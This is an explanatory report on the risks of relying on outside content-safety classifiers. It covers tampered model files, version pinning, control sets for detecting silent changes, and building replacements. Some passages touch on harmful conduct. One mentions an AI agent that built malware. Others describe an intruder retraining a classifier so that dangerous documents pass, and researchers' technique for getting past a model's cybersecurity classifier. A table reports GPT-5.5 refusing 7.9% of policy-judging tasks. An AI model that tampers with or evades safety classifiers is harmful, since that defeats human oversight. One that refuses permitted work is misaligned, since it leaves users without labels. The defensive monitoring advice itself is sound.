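That protection covers only the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake models from November 2026 whose malicious code was in the accompanying files and could run before the computer read any weights. One of the models had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on that model's page. Hugging Face disabled the repositories the same day, and JFrog, which found them, saw no sign of real victims. None of the coverage links them to a safety classifier. The software that opens model files can also have flaws. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks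 research team, found serious ones in code from Nvidia and Salesforce, and both companies have fixed them.

A safe file format also does not affect a classifier's decisions. If an intruder trains a version to ignore one subject, its weights are still ordinary numbers, and safetensors will store them like any others.

A bill of materials is a list of a product's parts. For a classifier, it should name the base model, the training datasets, any model that produced the labels, and the software, with versions and checksums. It shows only what someone recorded, and it can't detect tampering. It is mainly useful after an attack. In March, LiteLLM's developers warned that a project could be affected if another package had installed LiteLLM automatically. A team with a complete list could check this in minutes. For teams without one, volunteers wrote scripts that searched old build logs for the malicious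 versions.

The list has to include identifying details such as the publisher's name and a checksum, because an entry that just read "Privacy Filter" would fit both OpenAI's model and the fake. Lists that people write by hand are also likely to have gaps, since ModSleuth found dependencies that the models' own developers had not known about. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching a project's code, including comments and default settings, for every model name, then checking each important model and keeping a copy in the team's own storage.

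## Version pinning and tests for unannounced change

Version pinning means tying a pipeline to one identified version of a classifier so that the same text gets the same label next month. A team can fix the weights by saving its own copy of the classifier, but keeping the labels the same requires more than that.

### What a pin has to cover

In *Hacker's Paradise*, Talas and Hutchings used Perspective to score song lyrics from a cybercrime forum. One post full of swearwords scored only 0.18, but it scored 0.63 without the few mild lines of opinion that the poster had put above the lyrics. After more tests, they concluded that Perspective had a hidden length limit and read only the first 501 characters. Any text that began with 501 spaces scored 0.14, whatever came next.

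Users had little chance of noticing the limit on how much of a text Perspective scored. Jigsaw's documentation allowed requests of up to 20 kilobytes, and Perspective's responses listed the full length of the text as scored. The posts averaged 1,054 characters, so Perspective had scored only part of most of them. If Jigsaw had removed the limit without retraining the model, many of these posts would have got different scores.

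Two teams could use the same version of Perspective and the same threshold and still report different results, because they process the scores differently. Perspective returns one score for the whole text and others for sections of it. Pozzobon and colleagues found that RealToxicityPrompts used the whole-text score, while HELM used the score of the first section. The RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code does not. HELM also counted identical outputs only once but still divided by five, so a model that gave the same toxic answer five times was scored as 20% toxic.

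A model judge's prompt has to be pinned along with the model version, because a prompt that works with one version may fail with the next. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had language models score research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning spread out that version's scores (their standard deviation rose from 0.31 to 0.53) but made no difference to version 3.1.

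Changing the software or hardware that runs a model can also change its answers. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) hosted models themselves and made one change at a time. Their monitoring system detected a switch in serving software and a reduction in the precision of a model's stored weights, each at the next check. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

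| Part of the pin | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Checksum or snapshot name |
| Text preparation | How the pipeline cleans, splits and shortens text, and any length limit found by testing |
| Instructions | A judge's full prompt, output format and settings |
| Category definitions | The provider's wording on that date |
| Decision rule | Which score counts, the threshold, and what happens to a missing score |
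| Serving | Host, software version and numerical precision |

### How much protection each kind of pin gives

| Pin | Who can change the classifier | What ends the pin |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy with a checksum | The team | Software or hardware that can no longer run it |
| Provider's snapshot | The provider, against its own naming | Retirement |
| Open model on a host's servers | The host | The host's decision |
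| Alias | The provider | The next update |

Pinning a snapshot works only if the provider keeps serving the same model under that name, and Google has redirected a dated Gemini name to another model. Providers also retire snapshots. Among the general language models that OpenAI is about to retire, the dated snapshots will have lasted between about one year and two and a half years. OpenAI's list of models has a field for each model's shutdown date, so a short script can check daily whether a pinned judge is about to be shut down.

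An open model's name doesn't guarantee how it will behave, because the host decides how to run it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave noticeably different answers from the weights Meta had published. Some differed from Meta's weights more than a different model would have. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared hosts of another open model, Kimi K2. Nearly every check at DeepInfra detected a change, while the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable.

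Developers can probably pin OpenAI's moderation service by replacing the alias in their requests with the name of a dated snapshot. Hartmann and colleagues describe the service as a single alias behind which the model may change, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the snapshot as "available via OpenAI's API". One test request would confirm whether pinning works. The alias and the dated name probably lead to the same model today, since the June 2026 document still presents the September 2024 version as OpenAI's moderation model, so pinning would start to matter at the next upgrade.

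### When a pin goes stale

A frozen classifier keeps making the same mistakes and misses terms people invent later. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for retraining Perspective without announcing it, but they accept that new slurs and coded language gave the company good reason to retrain.

Pinning Perspective to its 2020 version would have preserved some obvious failures to detect toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues list a sentence containing the word "motherfucker's" that scored 0.11 in 2020 and 0.89 by 2023. OpenAI's moderation snapshot may have similar gaps, since the published evaluations date from its release and do not cover newer datasets.

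How long to keep a pin depends on what the classifier is for. A benchmark needs the same classifier for every model it compares, even if that classifier is imperfect. A training run needs the same reward throughout, and a filtered dataset needs a single filter. Guardrails need frequent updates because people look for ways around them. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5's original cybersecurity classifiers, the technique that Amazon's researchers found would still work. The team also needs a record of when each update happened.

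### Running two versions side by side

A team can usually get the benefit of an update without an abrupt change by running both versions for a while:

1. The old version keeps making the decisions, while the new one scores the same inputs without affecting anything.
2. The team measures label churn and separates the items that only the old version flags from those that only the new one flags.
3. People label the items on which the versions disagree.
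4. The team adjusts the threshold if necessary and repeats the comparison on fresh inputs.
5. On a date set in advance, the new version takes over. The team keeps both sets of scores so that it can compare later results with earlier ones.

Labelling only the disagreements saves a lot of work. Suppose the versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 comments, and people side with the new version on 180 and the old one on 120. The new version is then right on 60 more comments, which makes it 0.6 percentage points more accurate. The other 9,700 comments cannot affect this difference, because the versions are either both right or both wrong on each one.

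OpenAI advises developers to compare speed and cost as well as outputs before switching models. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns against changing a model and its prompt at the same time, because a team then can't tell which change caused a difference. If the new model needs a different prompt, the team can test it with the old prompt first.

Zhang and Yang made such a comparison with three pairs of judges on research proposals. They measured how many standard deviations the average score moved and how much of the top 30% changed.

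| Old and new judge | Average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Up 0.33 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | Down 0.11 (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 | Up 0.45 | 59% |

They recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the scores have moved but the ranking is the same, the team can convert old scores to the new scale. If the ranking has changed, conversion cannot recover it, so the team has to rescore the old items. If the new judge gives almost everything the same score, the team should not use it for that task. Mistral-Small 3.2 failed this way on proposals but still distinguished good code from bad in a smaller test, so a judge has to pass a test on the team's own material.

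Zhang and Yang report that about 200 requests are enough for the diagnosis. They set the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, and the diagnosis then worked on two further pairs, which is encouraging but limited evidence. The choice of test items also affects the measured gap. On items built to be clearly good or bad, Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations, nearly three times the gap on ordinary proposals.

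### Building a control set

Running two versions side by side works only if the team knows a new one exists. To catch unannounced changes, a team needs a control set, a fixed set of inputs that it rescores regularly. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM rescore a control set with Perspective whenever they add a model. If the results have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model and mark or remove any result they cannot redo.

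The same idea works for a filter, a reward or a guardrail:

1. Pick a few hundred inputs at random from the pipeline's own data. Add a separate group that scores close to the threshold, and another on the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm.
2. Have people label the inputs, so that the team can later tell an improvement from a fault.
3. Score everything several times with the code that the pipeline uses. Save the raw scores, the date and the model name in each response.
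4. Rescore the set on a schedule, and before and after any large job.
5. Compare the results item by item, not just the averages.
6. If something has changed, stop adding labels to permanent datasets until the cause is clear.

The random part of the set can be fairly small. If a share *p* of all labels has changed, the probability that *n* randomly chosen items include at least one changed label is

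1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of labels that changed | Items needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Between 2020 and 2023 Perspective changed its label on about 10% of the openings in RealToxicityPrompts, so rescoring 30 of them would probably have revealed the change. Tampering is much harder to catch this way. A team would need about 60,000 random items to notice the intruder in the earlier example, who let through 50 documents in a million. Testing a few dozen documents about dangerous techniques would be more efficient, but it would help only if they resembled the ones the intruder chose.

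Items near the threshold help because they change label most easily. In the earlier example, the threshold is 0.8 and every score drops by 0.05. If one comment in 200 scores between 0.80 and 0.85, a random set of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one such comment. If the team adds 50 comments spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85, about 25 of them will lose their flag. Counting these added comments would overstate the change, so the team should estimate churn from the random set only. Comparing raw scores is even more sensitive, since every score moves in this example.

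After finding a change, a team may want to know which errors have become more common. Chen and colleagues developed MASA, a method that estimates this for ordinary classifiers from fewer samples than simpler methods need.

### Random variation and false alarms

The formula assumes that an unchanged classifier always gives the same label, but a hosted language model often gives different labels for the same input. Developers can set it to choose its words partly at random, and its answers vary even without that setting. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives two reasons: the provider processes each request together with other people's, which slightly alters the calculation, and it may send successive requests to different hardware.

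Suppose an unchanged judge gives a different label to 1% of items each time, or about three in a set of 300. A single changed label is then not evidence that the judge has changed. If the team raises an alarm only at eight or more changed labels, about 1% of checks on an unchanged judge will give a false alarm. But if a real change alters another 1% of labels, the expected number rises only to six, and the chance of an alarm is about 26%, compared with the 95% from the formula. Scoring each item several times and taking the most common label reduces the noise but costs more.

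Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every day for a month on fresh data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of repeating a standard test each time a new score arrives. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li uses a method that stays valid however often the team looks. It works like a bet against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and regularly has the judge rescore one of a fixed set of human-labelled items. After each item, it multiplies the stake by

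1 + λ(q − g)

where *g* measures the gap between the judge's score and the human label, *q* is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge is unchanged, the factor averages 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If the judge has become stricter, *g* tends to be below *q* and the stake grows until it sets off the alarm. A second bet with the sign reversed catches a judge that has become more lenient. Li ran several bets at once, which requires a higher limit than 20.

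A fixed set of saved items also helps show whether the judge or the product has changed. A chatbot's scores can fall because the chatbot has become worse or because the judge has become stricter. The chatbot cannot affect the scores of old, saved items, so a change in those scores points to the judge. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product in the main configuration. After a switch to a stricter prompt, it was correct in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 on a second dataset.

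### Testing whether it is still the same model

Researchers have also developed tests for whether a provider is still running the same language model at all. Gao and colleagues' test, from 2024, compares two samples of answers to the same prompts. One comes from the service today, and the other from a trusted copy or from the same service at an earlier date. The test counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position, then computes

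distance = matches within sample A + matches within sample B − 2 × matches between A and B

where each term is an average. If the samples come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large a distance could arise by chance, the test shuffles the answers between the samples many times.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at detecting a reduction to 16-bit precision, a mild form of compression. One audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

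*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports worse results. When a provider had replaced smaller models with compressed versions, the power never reached 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than raising alarms at random. The paper also warns that the same model can look different on two hosts that use different serving software. A customer who suspects fraud would consider that a false alarm, but a team that needs stable labels would want to know about it.

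*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test for unannounced changes that uses the token probabilities some services return with their answers. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token and compares the average probabilities of the possible tokens over time. It can detect one additional training step, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach returned these probabilities.

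Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do almost as well without them. They look for prompts to which two different first tokens are almost equally likely, and set the temperature, which controls randomness, as low as possible. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by *d*, it picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

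where *T* is the temperature. With *T* at 0.01, a change in *d* from 0 to 0.02 moves the probability from 50% to 88%. If *d* had been 1, the same change would have had no visible effect. These prompts are sensitive for the same reason as comments near a threshold.

The table compares how accurately the tests detect small, deliberate changes to open models. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last row comes from a larger group of models, so its comparison with the other rows is approximate.

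| Test | What it needs from the service | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of about 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | One-token answers | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial services every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

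The system from Leshin and colleagues needs 800 short requests per check. It detected most changes immediately, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which compares each answer from a service with about 100 answers from a copy of the model that the team runs itself. This is possible only with open models, and a team that can run the model has less need for a host.

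These tests cannot replace a control set. They can show that a model has changed, but not why or whether any labels have changed. They also mostly use short, harmless prompts. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier, the answer to "x" presumably stayed the same, while many biology documents stopped going to the fallback model. A cheap hourly test is most useful as a signal to rescore the control set early.

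### What contracts and the law add

Providers often say little about changes when asked. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that, of four companies contacted about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model, but its moderation guide contains no such promise about upgrades.

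A paying customer can also ask for a contract that requires advance notice of any change to the parts of the pin that the provider controls, and a period in which both versions are available. A clause about "material" changes leaves the provider to decide what is material. It would be better to agree on a control set and a limit on how many of its labels can change, such as 1%. Users of free services have little power to negotiate these terms.

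The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives some developers a stronger position. Article 25 covers companies that supply components for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article does not mention change notices, but a provider whose safety tests depend on one version of a classifier could reasonably argue that it needs them. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Most of the uses described so far, such as filtering training text or moderating a chatbot, are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

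The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework advises organisations to regularly monitor risks from third-party resources, including pre-trained models, and to have contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems. A control set is one way to do the monitoring. It would still be needed even if providers had a binding duty to give notice of changes, because a provider cannot announce an intruder's change that it has not discovered, and may not think to announce a move to new hardware.

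## Building an internal or publicly owned replacement

A team can use a control set to detect that its classifier has changed, but the provider still decides what the classifier does and how long it stays available. The team can end that dependence through internal replication, which means building and running its own classifier to do the same job. Universities, governments and nonprofits can also build classifiers for many teams to share.

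### The steps of internal replication

1. State what the classifier should detect. Write down the categories, with borderline examples on both sides of each line.
2. Archive the outside classifier's scores on the pipeline's own data, with the dates, the threshold and any version name. This is only possible while the service is running.
3. Have people label a random sample of texts, plus some that score close to the threshold.
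4. Train a classifier on the labels, or choose an existing one.
5. Compare the old classifier, the new one and the human labels on texts that played no part in the training.
6. Run both classifiers side by side, with the old one still making the decisions.
7. Switch on a planned date. Save the new classifier's weights and keep the archive.

The first step is to decide what the replacement should detect, which is easy to skip because the outside classifier already seems to define the task. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores for tweets from the US Congress with human labels for political incivility. Perspective's F1 score did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold, so an exact copy of it would have been just as bad at finding incivility.

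*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government built for local speech, which often mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The developers wrote a list of six harms, then had six people and six language models label examples. They used a statistical test to choose the three models that agreed best with the people, and those three labelled the rest of the data. The final training set had only 26,207 texts, and most of the benefit came from local ones. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for both together.

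The table compares F1 scores on two sets of local text and on an English test set that OpenAI published.

| Classifier | Singlish (local English) | Tamil | OpenAI's English set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 64.0 | 7.4 | 77.1 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 55.2 | 47.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 60.6 | 73.0 | 77.5 |

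The comparison somewhat favours LionGuard 2, because the local test sets in the table use its list of harms and every classifier had to use a threshold of 0.5. But its lead on Singlish is large. The last column shows the downside of specialising.

LionGuard 2 also depends partly on an outside company. It first sends each text to OpenAI, which returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The government's own part is a tiny classifier that takes those numbers as input and can be retrained in under two minutes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a change to OpenAI's embedding model could force them to retrain and retest the classifier.

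The team could have avoided depending on OpenAI without losing accuracy, but it would have needed more computing time. In a pilot, it trained the downloadable Llama Guard 3 on local data, and the model scored 89.8 on Singlish, compared with 85.8 for the version with OpenAI's embeddings. On the team's own test set, the two were almost equal. Training Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on one data-centre graphics card, instead of a minute on an ordinary processor, and the larger model would also cost more to run.

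### What 97% agreement can hide

Suppose the old classifier flags 50 of 1,000 texts, and the new one flags 35 of those and 15 others. They agree on 970 texts, or 97%, but the new classifier misses 30% of the texts the old one flagged.

The 97% sounds good because most texts are harmless and neither classifier flags them. A classifier that never flagged anything would agree with the old one 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

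kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each classifier flagged 5% of texts at random, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of texts. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Kappa doesn't show which classifier is right, so people have to label the texts. Suppose they find this:

| | Texts | Harmful texts among them |
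|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers flag | 35 | 30 |
| Only the old one flags | 15 | 5 |
| Only the new one flags | 15 | 9 |
| Neither flags | 935 | 16 |

The old classifier catches 35 of the 60 harmful texts and flags 15 harmless ones, while the new one catches 39 and flags 11. The new one looks slightly better, although a lead of nine texts to five could easily be due to chance. If that lead were reversed, agreement would still be 97%, but the new classifier would be worse.

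Labelling only the disagreements would have missed the 16 harmful texts in the last row. Finding such texts takes a lot of work. With 60 harmful texts, the estimate that the new classifier catches 65% of them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reducing that to three points would take nearly 1,000 harmful texts, which means labelling about 16,000 randomly chosen texts. At 30 seconds each, that is about 135 hours of work for one person.

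### Copying the scores or rebuilding the function

A team can train its classifier to predict the outside classifier's scores or train it on new human labels. Copying the scores is cheaper and makes it easier to continue an old series of results, but the copy learns the original's errors and adds some of its own. A copy of Perspective would probably also score German text too high, and this error would look like accuracy if the team evaluated the copy against Perspective's scores.

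A copy of a provider's classifier also inherits any gap between the provider's published definition and what the classifier measures. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the labelling instructions require only one of the two. Someone who copied the scores and quoted the public definition would therefore be claiming a narrower definition of toxicity than their classifier uses.

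New labels can correct such problems, but they make new results harder to compare with old ones. The team can measure the difference by scoring the texts in the archive from step 2 with the new classifier. Old scores can also help the team choose which texts people should label, as long as some of the texts are chosen at random.

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) built a classifier without collecting any labels. They gave Meta's Llama-2-Chat a conversation, asked whether it was safe to write the next turn, and counted the conversation as toxic if the probability of "no" was at least 0.5. At best, their classifiers outperformed OpenAI's service and Perspective by 28.4%. The method relies on the idea of what is unsafe that Meta trained into the model, though a saved copy of the model will not change.

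Cheruvu and colleagues also made training less sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. They replaced the replies it flagged with harmless ones, then trained the chatbot to prefer the replacements. This reduced toxicity even when the classifier's ability to detect one kind of toxic text had fallen by up to 85%. A team that fine-tunes a chatbot may therefore gain more from a training method that tolerates classifier errors than from a slightly better classifier.

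### What providers allow

Providers' terms limit how a team can use the output of their models. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute them or offer them commercially to others. A company can therefore train an internal filter on GPT's labels. A team that wants to publish its classifier, as Singapore's government did, can't rely on the exemption and would have to show that the classifier does not compete with OpenAI's products.

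The exception does not cover "model extraction", which the agreement prohibits separately. Asking GPT to apply a team's own policy to the team's own texts looks safe. Sending the moderation service millions of texts to reproduce its scores is riskier, and the agreement does not specify at what point use becomes extraction.

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, quotes Anthropic's Commercial Terms as forbidding customers to use its services to build a competing product or train competing models without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same clause. The clause has no exception for classifiers, so a team that wants to train one on Claude's labels should ask Anthropic first. Using labels from an open model with a permissive licence avoids most of these questions.

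### Detoxify and open guard models

Teams that don't want to train a classifier can download one. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Hartmann and colleagues also quote its documentation, which warns that Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

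Guard models are language models trained to check prompts and answers. Some newer ones let users write their own policy. The table draws on lists in *TRACE* (2026) and *RePolicy* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Latest listed version | Accepts a user's own policy or categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 1 to 12 | 2025 | No |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2 and 9 | 2024 | No |
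| NemotronGuard | Nvidia | 8 | 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 and 120 | 2025 | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | 0.6 and 8 | 2026 | Yes |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8 | 2026 | Yes |

The "no" for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma conflicts with Hartmann and colleagues, who describe both as taking a written policy. Both descriptions may be partly right, since a model can accept a policy in its prompt and still mostly follow the categories it learned in training. A team that edits the policy for either model should check that the model's decisions change.

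OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the model with an ordinary classifier, which is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. A new policy therefore requires new labels and retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input with each text and reasons about it before giving a verdict. It comes without a default policy, so the testers in *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write their own to compare it with other models.

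The next table gives results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The first column is the percentage of texts that a model classified correctly under every one of several policies at once. The other two are F1 scores on public test sets.

| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
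| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model did as well as the larger one on the public datasets, which makes it the better choice for most teams. The ToxicChat scores may partly measure agreement with Perspective, which supplied almost half of that dataset's labels. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

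Long policies are much harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with policies of roughly 16 to 33 rules, and asked which rules the conversation broke. An answer counted as an exact match only if it named every broken rule and no others. The table shows the percentage of exact matches at three levels of difficulty.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Same, with invented concepts |
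|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Checking one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's result on rules with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. Part of the improvement came from giving the model each rule together with its exceptions. The method requires a separate request for every rule, or about 29 per conversation at this level. A real policy with five clear rules should be much easier than any of these tests.

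GPT-5.5 refused to answer in 7.9% of cases when given the whole policy, compared with 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. The scores exclude these refusals, so a team that needs a label for every text may prefer gpt-oss-safeguard-120b even where it is less accurate.

### The policy needs a version too

Saving a guard model's weights is not enough to preserve its decisions, because editing the policy can change them. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had language models judge whether AI agents had acted safely, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. One kind of rewording raised the share of flipped verdicts by up to 9.1 percentage points compared with rerunning the models on the same policy. For three of the four main models, the most disruptive edit was moving an exception out of its rule and into a section at the start of the policy.

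Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The judges' verdicts clearly depended on the policy's content, but also on its wording. Overall, harmless rewording caused no extra flips in a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol. Weng and colleagues did not test dedicated guard models, which may be more or less stable.

A team should therefore save each policy under a version number and rescore its control set after every edit, including edits that only tidy the language. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) also offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. These can save a small team a lot of work, but a program that always downloads the newest version would make the team dependent on OpenAI's edits.

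### A publicly governed instrument

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should own the tools they measure with. They set out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, five technical and five about governance.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A version that researchers can cite and call again |
| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops working |
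| Contextuality | Scores that consider who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests for every language |
| Independence | Open-source code, no controlling company, and no grading of models whose training data the tool labelled |
| Transparency | Public weights, training data and labelling instructions |
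| Legitimacy | Definitions written with the people whom abuse affects |
| Accountability | Regular outside audits, with published corrections |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that no single one can end the service |

They conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. That is fair for classifiers as published, but a team can meet the first requirement itself by saving an open model, its policy and its settings. Meeting the second requires a test on human-labelled text from the team's own product. The governance requirements are harder because a team cannot meet them alone. For example, LionGuard 2 is publicly owned, but one government defines the harms and, as far as its documentation shows, maintains the classifier.

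As a first contribution, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They sent about 6.2 million texts to Perspective between May and August 2026, and it scored 95.7% of them. Most of the rest were in unsupported languages, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record includes the time of the request and scores for toxicity and five related attributes. After Perspective closes, developers can use the archive to see where their new classifiers' decisions differ from Perspective's.

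The archive contains identifiers rather than texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared. It also can't show how Perspective would have scored a text in 2021. Its creators recommend it only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons and want new evaluations to use human labels where possible.

Shared ownership has precedents. Meta started Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, and transferred it in 2022 to MLCommons, a nonprofit whose working group on AI risk includes companies, universities and civil society. MLCommons also maintains AILuminate, a versioned safety benchmark. The Dynabench transfer shows that a company can hand over a measurement tool instead of closing it. But a toxicity classifier needs more upkeep than most benchmarks, because someone has to keep collecting labels as language changes, and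 a hosted one also has to answer requests continuously.

Funding is a serious obstacle because research grants usually end long before a classifier stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues give no cost estimate, but they call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that ROOST, a nonprofit that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, already has $27 million for open safety tools. But OpenAI trained that model, so the project does not yet show that a nonprofit can produce and maintain one without a large company.

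The other obstacle is privacy. A classifier needs information about the speaker to distinguish a reclaimed slur from an insult. Collecting that information creates records about people who are often already targets of abuse. Publishing details about the people who labelled the data could expose them too. Releasing identifiers instead of texts solved this problem for the archive, but a classifier that reads whole conversations needs the texts themselves.

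### The case for staying with a provider

Good classification takes a lot of computing, even for a large company. OpenAI reports that in some recent launches, checking content with its Safety Reasoner took up to 16% of all computing. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out the relevant texts, and the Safety Reasoner reviews only those. A smaller team can copy this design, but any relevant text the first classifier misses will not be reviewed.

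Expertise is harder to buy than computing. Someone has to write the policy, train the labelers, check each language and respond when users find a way around the classifier. Even academic specialists have built hate speech models that did worse than Perspective.

A large provider also sees more abuse. Jigsaw trained Perspective on 38 million records, about 1,450 times as many as were used for LionGuard 2. The difference matters most for new attacks. If one request in 100,000 uses a new trick, a product with 10,000 requests a day receives it about once every ten days. A provider with 100 million requests a day receives it 1,000 times a day and can retrain its classifier before most of its customers have encountered it.

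Hidden dependence can also occur when an organization owns the classifier. The undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues described were inside one company. An internal classifier needs the same version names, control set and notices of change as an outside one. It also needs more than one person who knows how to retrain it.

These are good reasons not to replace every outside classifier, but they are weaker for benchmarks and training filters, which need a fixed standard.

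### An outside second opinion

A team can also run its own classifier and use an outside one as a check. The earlier example with 60 harmful texts shows how the results depend on the rule for combining the two classifiers. The last row assumes that people judge every disagreement correctly.

| Rule | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The internal classifier decides | 39 | 11 |
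| Flag if either classifier does | 44 | 21 |
| Flag only if both do | 30 | 5 |
| Flag if both do, and have people settle disagreements | 44 | 5 |

Human review of disagreements gives the best result and limits the provider's power. If the provider retrains its classifier, the team gets more or fewer disagreements to review, but the new version cannot block a text by itself. Under the "either" rule, an update that flags too much would immediately block harmless texts. If the provider closes the service, the internal classifier takes over all the decisions.

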